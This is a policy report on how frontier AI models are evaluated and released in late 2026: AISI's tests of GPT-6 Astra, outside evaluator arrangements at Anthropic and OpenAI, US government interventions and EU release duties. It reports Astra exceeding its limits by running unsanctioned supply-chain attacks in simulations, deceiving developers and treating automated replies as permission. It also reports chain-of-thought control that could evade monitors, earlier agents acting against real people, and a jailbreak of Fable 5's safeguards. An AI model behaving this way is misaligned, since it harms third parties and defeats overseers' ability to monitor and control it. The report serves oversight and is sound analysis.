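A supply-chain attack tampers with a component that other software relies on, so the damage can spread to everyone who uses that software. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September 2026, reports on whether Astra would attempt such attacks when its only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity exercise. AISI had good reason to investigate this, because earlier in the year AI agents in one of its routine tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

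This time AISI simulated everything, using other language models to produce the reply to each of Astra's commands, so nothing Astra did could reach a real network. In the scenarios, somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. AISI turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, filters designed to block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

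According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a successful supply-chain attack, compared with 6.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and none of GPT-5.5's. Astra also deceived simulated software developers during these runs. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

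The 29.2% figure does not describe the public version, which has the classifiers switched on. OpenAI also monitors all outside use in which Astra operates tools. AISI's test did not measure how well either safeguard works, so the result cannot show that the public version is safe, either.

The result does reveal a tendency in the model itself, which every product that uses the same weights starts with. OpenAI had said that its safeguards for Astra needed to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. AISI tested for the second risk, and careful selection of customers offers little protection against it. A trustworthy bank that uses the model without filters may be more exposed than a stranger who uses it with filters. The regulator might therefore have more reason to worry about this risk at the thirty firms it has already cleared than among the public.

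AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly judges to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would treat real ones. But in some earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then went outside the bounds set for them, so a model's remark that "this is only a test" is not very reassuring.

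OpenAI had already published some of AISI's results in the Astra system card on 3 September, with different figures. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, the behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it appeared in 2 of 500. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time, so the 12% and the later 29.2% probably come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting. The difference is not evidence that the model got worse during September. For a customer, the drop to 2 in 500 may be the most useful result, because it suggests that clear instructions prevent most of these attacks but not all.

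AISI tested Astra before its release. OpenAI published a summary of the results on the day the release began, and AISI published its own account 25 days later. OpenAI had the results in time to act on them, but a company deciding on launch day whether to adopt Astra could read them only in OpenAI's summary.

### Why a finding has a date

On 1 December, AISI published results from a harder test of the same model. The test, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does commercially sensitive research, with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. By then Astra had been on the market for almost three months. Even if OpenAI had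 not changed the model in that time, outsiders knew more about what it could do because AISI had built a better test.

This finding is also narrow in scope. AISI had again disabled the safeguards, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, its security updates dated from before September, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A company with newer updates and an alert security team might fare better.

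Evaluators sometimes have to correct a result. Nineteen days after launch, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the tests the first time.

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which carries out audits for Congress, released a report on its covert tests of four public platforms. Covert testing has the advantage that developers cannot prepare for it. But a developer can tighten or loosen the filters on a hosted product overnight without changing its name, so such tests describe the platforms on the days the auditors used them. Anyone relying on the results months later should repeat at least some of the tests.

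Evaluators can also separate their work from product launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies over a stated period and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals. This approach suits dangers that arise inside a company before any launch, but it is less helpful to a regulator who must decide about one product by a certain date.

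### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|
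| Lowest (SecureBio) | Information for a narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Middle | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it may challenge in public |
| Highest (METR) | Roughly what an employee assessing risk would see | The evaluator, on terms similar to the middle tier |

METR's team has company computers and office space. Anthropic's staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes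 justify it.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say whether it thinks they were justified without revealing the redacted text. METR had done similar work with less access. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, draws on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. The public cannot check those passages but knows that an outsider has read them.

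SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. For now, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so readers of a favourable review could not tell whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

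Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, enough access and the freedom to publish. SecureBio's arrangement falls short on freedom to publish, on a subject where an outside opinion is especially valuable. Some restriction is reasonable because a careless sentence about biological weapons might help someone build one, but redaction rules like METR's would keep out the dangerous details without giving Anthropic control over the conclusions.

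The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. An employee may be more willing to mention a worrying result when no manager is listening. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promised that its report on Anthropic would openly describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. A regulator needs this information to decide whether a finding still applies.

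### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November and described them in the post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors receive some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

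Anthropic starts METR with an employee's access and lists the exceptions, whereas OpenAI starts with a question and grants the access needed to answer it. OpenAI's approach may go deeper in places, since its list of resources includes source code, but an evaluator will find it harder to pursue a problem that nobody thought of when they agreed on the question.

Apollo is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will study subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions, and will assess four claims:

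1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) do not elicit it.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A clean record of internal use is weak evidence unless somebody would have noticed subversion, so much of the argument depends on the claim about detection. The Astra system card gives some reason to doubt that claim. When testers instructed Astra to write its chain of thought in a particular way, it complied in 60.9% of cases where the chain was about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control could leave out whatever the monitors look for. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complicated reasoning inside ordinary text, so the doubt mainly concerns tasks that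 need little written reasoning. Even if Apollo confirms all four claims, the regulator will not know whether outside users could misuse the public version.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. An employee's warning can lead Apollo to investigate, but Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined.

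METR's role at OpenAI is much narrower than its role at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using checkpoints, training records and the output of the company's monitors. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another test of the monitors. METR has said that its work gives no assurance of safety. The warning is justified, because a search of one training run can find problems but can rarely rule them out.

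Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

Zvi welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose well, but he argues that they do not meet Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He adds that some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says they fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. Whether OpenAI has broken the pledge depends partly on how soon a second phase follows and how much access it brings.

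### Whether an evaluator can stop a release

None of the announced terms gives an evaluator the power to block a release. Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's agreements determine what outsiders may see and publish. AISI has described its work with the two companies as voluntary, and the decision to launch Astra was OpenAI's alone. AISI found that the model would carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and OpenAI reported this in the system card and went ahead with the launch. OpenAI may have been right to do so, since the public version has safeguards that AISI had switched off for its tests.

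Evaluators have some indirect power. A developer that ignores a serious public warning gives customers and politicians a reason to object, and looks much worse if the warning proves correct. The warning can affect a launch only if it appears while the developer can still change its plans. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish, or whose report arrives a month after the launch, has much less influence.

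### Disputes over independence

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies feared the reports would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, which fits the terms it announced that week.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, but a trade secret can also be evidence about risk. OpenAI, for example, says it is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. An evaluator without access to the architecture could not check such a claim, and under Anthropic's terms, METR would need an exception from the company to get that access.

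The companies also choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence. An evaluator who hopes for another invitation may soften a harsh report. Even if every evaluator is honest, a company can favour those whose methods tend to produce reassuring results. Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that banks do not choose their examiners, who work for an authority that can order a bank to change. Better contracts between developers and evaluators cannot fully solve this problem, because the developer decides whom to offer a contract.

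Money is a more manageable problem. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably survive the loss of any one developer's cooperation, although its funders may have their own interests. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. A large consultancy might hope to sell an AI developer other services, so it would help if Accenture and Anthropic disclosed any other business between them.

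Goodfire's position is more awkward because it helps OpenAI's researchers debug their training runs, so it is partly assessing the results of its own advice. Zvi thinks its work for OpenAI looks a lot like ordinary contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is some evidence of its independence, but a regulator should not treat its conclusions as an audit.

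The field is also small. METR now works inside both companies, and Apollo has tested models from both. To limit the flow of secrets, Anthropic separates the METR team it works with from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material. This protects Anthropic, but it also prevents the colleagues best qualified to find a mistake in the team's work from checking the evidence behind it.

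## Conditional approval by the US government

In June 2026, the US government forced a developer to cut off users of a frontier model, which no outside evaluator can do. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models. Two weeks after the cut-off, OpenAI limited the launch of its own next model at the government's request. Both times, the government then allowed release in parts, so these cases are the closest real equivalents to the imagined regulator's decision about the thirty firms.

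### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and a voluntary framework through which developers could show their models to the government. The agencies also had to set a threshold on the classified tests at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, makes that designation after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

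Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not be covered. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may therefore not know in advance whether a model will reach the threshold. The firm adds that foreign developers may have trouble at home if they hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

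Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and can work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will use the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The order also directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

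News reports disagree about when the 30 days end. An Associated Press story in Newsday described up to a month of vetting before public release, while a Reuters story in TechCentral described up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The order's text supports Reuters, since the period runs until developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes this wording in its summary but later describes the review as taking place before public release. Both descriptions are true of a model that goes to partners first, but they imply different things about the months between partner release and public release.

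Suppose the government receives a model on 1 September, the thirty banks and power companies get it on 1 October, and the public gets it on 1 February. The order's access period ends on 1 October. The developer may retrain the model and rewrite its filters over the next four months, but the order doesn't provide for another review before the public launch. It also sets no separate timetable for a developer that skips the partner stage. The framework may cover both situations, but the government has kept it secret.

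Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the order. Nothing in the text requires it to wait for the results. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

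Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. So under the order alone, the government cannot make a developer submit a model, and a developer that does submit one cannot sue if the agencies keep it longer than 30 days.

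### The testing agreements

The government already had a civilian tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May, a month before the order, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover testing before and after a model's public release, as well as joint research. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their major new models before and after public release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

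Developers often give models to CAISI with their safeguards reduced or removed, so the test results describe the model weights rather than the public product. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, some of which can take place in classified facilities.

CAISI produces findings, but nothing in NIST's announcement gives it a say in whether a company launches a model. NIST describes any product improvements that follow as voluntary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The June order then gave the NSA the most important judgement, which is whether a model is covered. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, and NIST's director takes part only on the Secretary's behalf.

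### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in early June. Like their successors, the two products shared one underlying model and differed in their filters and permitted users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Although the government took part in the tests, Anthropic did not need its permission to launch.

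At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both products for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. The government used its export-control powers, which can apply inside the country because US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export.

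CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic still switched off both products for every customer, including Americans, and said this was the only way to be sure of complying. It presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other companies to consider whether they now needed controls to check their users' nationality.

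The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass.

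Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making them look weak. If its account is accurate, the comparison with GPT-5.5 is a good argument, because withdrawing one model doesn't protect anyone from an ability that a rival's product offers freely. Officials may have worried more about what the technique implied than about the flaws it had found. Someone who discovers a narrow jailbreak within days of a launch may find a broader one later, and Anthropic itself had said that universal jailbreaks would probably turn up eventually. In its defence, Anthropic said that it had made jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop and would detect and stop the successful ones. It argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

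On 26 June, Anthropic said the government had allowed it to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although TechCentral relayed an Axios report that the limits on it might end within about a week. Fable 5 later returned as well.

Mythos 5, the product with fewer safeguards, came back first, even though it has the same weights as Fable 5. This order suggests that the government was judging who could use the model and which safeguards limited their access to its abilities, rather than the model alone. A jailbreak of Fable 5 matters because it might give a stranger abilities meant only for vetted Mythos users. A trusted organisation with Mythos 5 already has many of those abilities, so it gains little from the jailbreak. The government has not published its reasoning, so this explanation is an inference from the order of events.

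### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone at once. Shortly before the launch, The Information reported that Sam Altman had told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Engadget's *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* adds that the talks involved the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Lutnick.

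OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, gave a milder account. It said the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part, which is different from asking permission to serve each customer. But The Next Web (2026) cited Bloomberg as also reporting customer-by-customer approval, and Altman wrote on X that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". His complaint is hard to understand if OpenAI only sent the government a list. According to The Stack, Bloomberg also reported that 20 partners got access through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service.

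OpenAI complied, but said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because such a process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems. It described the preview as a short-term step and the best route to wider release while the government developed a repeatable process. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing.

OpenAI kept its safeguards on during the preview and wanted to learn whether they interrupted legitimate work. A small group of partners can show this quite well. OpenAI relied on human testers and more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks for evidence about attackers. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models, did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of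 an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, warned that limits on American models threatened to slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. A 13-day delay alone seems unlikely to do much of either. Unpredictable delays are a bigger problem, because a developer has to sign contracts and reserve computing power before it knows when it can sell the product.

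The order's access period ends when partners get the model, but with GPT-5.6 the government reportedly also chose the partners and then decided when the public could get access.

### Partial, conditional or provisional

Whether these decisions were approvals depends on what would have happened without them. While the directive stood, Anthropic could not lawfully give foreign nationals access to either product, so lifting the ban was legally an approval. The case of American users is less clear because, by Anthropic's account, the directive had never barred them. The company had cut them off because it could not serve them separately, so the government's permission may have mattered to them mainly in practice.

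OpenAI cited no law that stopped it from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But the government had just cut off its main rival's product without warning, and OpenAI waited for the government's agreement. If the reports about that agreement are right, it was in practice an approval.

Both approvals were partial. The US government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations without deciding on Fable 5, and it approved GPT-5.6 for a small group of customers while all others had to wait.

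It is much harder to show that either was conditional. The government may well have attached terms to the return of Mythos 5, such as which employees could use it, but the Reuters account mentions none. OpenAI had to share its partners' names before they got access, but this was a one-time prerequisite, not a continuing condition. OpenAI also ran misuse monitors throughout the preview, but it presented them as its own safeguards.

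GPT-5.6 comes closer to provisional approval, because testing continued while the partners used the models and everyone expected another decision within weeks. But that decision was about public access. OpenAI did not suggest that the government would later confirm or withdraw the partners' access, so the preview is better described as a partial approval followed by a general one. The directive of 12 June looks more like a provisional refusal, because the government acted on early evidence about one technique and partly reversed itself two weeks later.

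If the imagined regulator wants to be able to withdraw the thirty firms' access when a filter fails, it should put that condition in writing when it grants the access. Otherwise, a firm can reasonably say that nobody told it the access could be withdrawn.

### The framework nobody outside has read

The agencies finished the framework on schedule, by 1 August, and the White House invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then, and that people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. The White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework.

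By mid-October it still had not. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release review results, or even say whether a company took part. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot tell what standards Astra had to meet, or whether a poor result would have had any consequences.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and the questions might also describe attack methods. It is less clear why it would need to hide the rules on how long a review lasts, who takes part and what happens afterwards. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to release the framework.

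Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out. A small developer might have to decide whether to submit a model without knowing how the government would handle it. If the rules turned out to cover the model, the developer would have had less time to prepare than its larger rivals.

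Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is important to AISI, which depends on early access to American models. AISI tested Astra before its September release, so the framework has evidently not cut off its access entirely. A rule that American agencies must test first would be less drastic than cutting off access, but it could still reduce AISI's testing time. The order's wording would allow such a rule, because the government might treat AISI as one of the "other trusted partners" who get a covered model only after the American review. If OpenAI or Anthropic kept its launch date fixed, each extra day of American testing would leave AISI one day less, and AISI has sometimes had under a week.

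### CAISI loses its public voice

CAISI might have offset some of this secrecy by publishing its own results. On 10 June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what the leading models could do. The centre did stop publishing them.

The centre had also become much less stable. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes a director who was hired and fired within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its new name, CAISSI, follows Trump's preference for "super intelligence"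 over "artificial intelligence".

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Kratsios and Cairncross run the two White House offices that reportedly took part in the talks over GPT-5.6. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

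Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen at once. Findings are more useful when they reach decision-makers quickly than when they stay in another department, but if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot compare the White House's announcements with the original findings.

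### The White House Accord

On 29 September, after the summer's incidents with rogue agents, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

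Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the accord does not prescribe a test method.

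The accord changes little about release decisions. The government does not review the model under the accord, and the board committee is responsible for fixing any problems. Crowell & Moring thought the White House had apparently gone in the opposite direction from its June order.

The companies have since agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December they undertook to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. These dates give outsiders something to check, though the Associated Press had reported a month earlier that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises. A federal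 task force that Trump set up in October is also due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The government has relied on quite different powers in its dealings with developers, and in one case on no stated power at all.

| Government action | Legal basis | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests | Voluntary agreements with each company | Most of the recent results |
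| Review of covered models | Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any licensing power | The threshold, the standards and which models besides Astra went through it |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | The evidence, and the terms on which access returned |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None stated; OpenAI described a request | Who approved customers, and on what grounds |
| White House Accord | A voluntary pledge | How the government will check compliance |

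The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these actions add up to licensing, though Congress never passed a licensing law. It says the administration now sets the standards a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. The export directive showed what could happen to a developer that displeased the government, and OpenAI agreed to a limited release two weeks later. The think tank concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime.

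People with different politics have reached similar conclusions. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that favours technological development, called the order an involuntary preapproval scheme when Trump signed it. In FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the same writer said events had confirmed this description. Ropes & Gray had predicted more cautiously that voluntary reviews could become something companies were expected to accept.

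The government responds that participation is voluntary. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing of the accord. Companies may also have their own reasons to take part. Just Security suggests looking at how such arrangements give power to both the White House and the industry. For example, a developer that joins the review helps choose the trusted partners and perhaps gets some warning of trouble.

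The facts of June support the government on one point: Fable 5 went on sale without a licence, and the government intervened only afterwards. A power to recall a product differs from a power to license it. Food regulators can recall contaminated lettuce, but farmers don't need their permission to sell each new crop. The comparison weakens when the government can order a recall at any time, for undisclosed reasons, and remove a product with hundreds of millions of users in an evening. A sensible developer would then ask before releasing a product, which is more or less what OpenAI did.

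This arrangement can also be harder on developers than a real licence would be. A licensing law normally sets out criteria and a deadline, and lets a rejected applicant see the reasons and appeal. Anthropic got a letter without details, and OpenAI has not published the criteria in the request it received. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could abuse such freedom. In its hypothetical example, the administration secretly names one political party a trusted partner before an election and refuses the other. It also points to the Defense Department's legal fight with Anthropic since February as a reason to suspect retaliation. The limits on GPT-5.6 weaken that suspicion somewhat, since they fell on a company that had recently signed a Pentagon contract, but they do not reduce the danger of secret favouritism.

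Most of the critics want the government to keep the power to intervene. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and asks Congress for a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic said, on the night it shut the models down, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order already provides much of what such a process would need, above all a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A House bill introduced in November would make the NSA's review compulsory.

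"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6 in June and July. It is less certain that a licensing system has existed since then. Both cases that critics rely on came before the agencies had finished the framework, and OpenAI reported no trouble with the review of Astra. The best evidence against such a system would be a developer that declined the review, released a covered model anyway and suffered no retaliation. This could already have happened without the public knowing, because companies do not have to say whether they took part.

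## Release duties in law: the EU, the US states and China

The European Union has detailed legal rules for releasing frontier models, but developers do not need EU approval before putting a model on sale. The American states that have legislated mainly require developers to publish information. China comes closest to requiring permission before release, although its officials look mostly at the content a chatbot produces. The regimes differ in what a developer must do before release, whether anyone else must approve it, what duties an update triggers, and who can restrict or withdraw the model afterwards.

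### Before release in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are roughly the most capable models on the market, and a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

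Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that deals with release. Independent experts led the chapter's drafting.

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment. The signatory identifies the risks, which always include mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and compares the results with limits it has set itself in advance, leaving a safety margin. If a risk is too high, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the process. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, a judgement it makes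 itself.

The developer explains its decision in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the finding that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. It includes the relevant test results, at least five random samples from each of those tests, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. It also describes each version the developer offers and how their safeguards differ, which matters for pairs like Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The developer must disclose whether outsiders, including governments, influenced its decision, so a company in OpenAI's position with GPT-5.6 would probably have to tell the AI Office about the US government's role.

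The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office does not have to approve it. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. For a launch on Monday 1 March 2027, the full report could arrive on 22 March, after three weeks of public use. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding but can leave out the detailed test results. The AI Office also needs staff to read these reports, and the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

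Developers must also have independent outside evaluators test the model. An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. The requirement does not apply to models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, or to developers who searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Developers who found nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

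After release, developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when a finding would itself increase the danger. SecureBio's current terms are more restrictive because Anthropic must approve publication, though a review of a risk report may not be the kind of testing this rule covers.

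### From partners to the public

Under the AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges. If some of the thirty banks and power companies are in the EU, the full assessment is probably due before they get access, months before the public launch.

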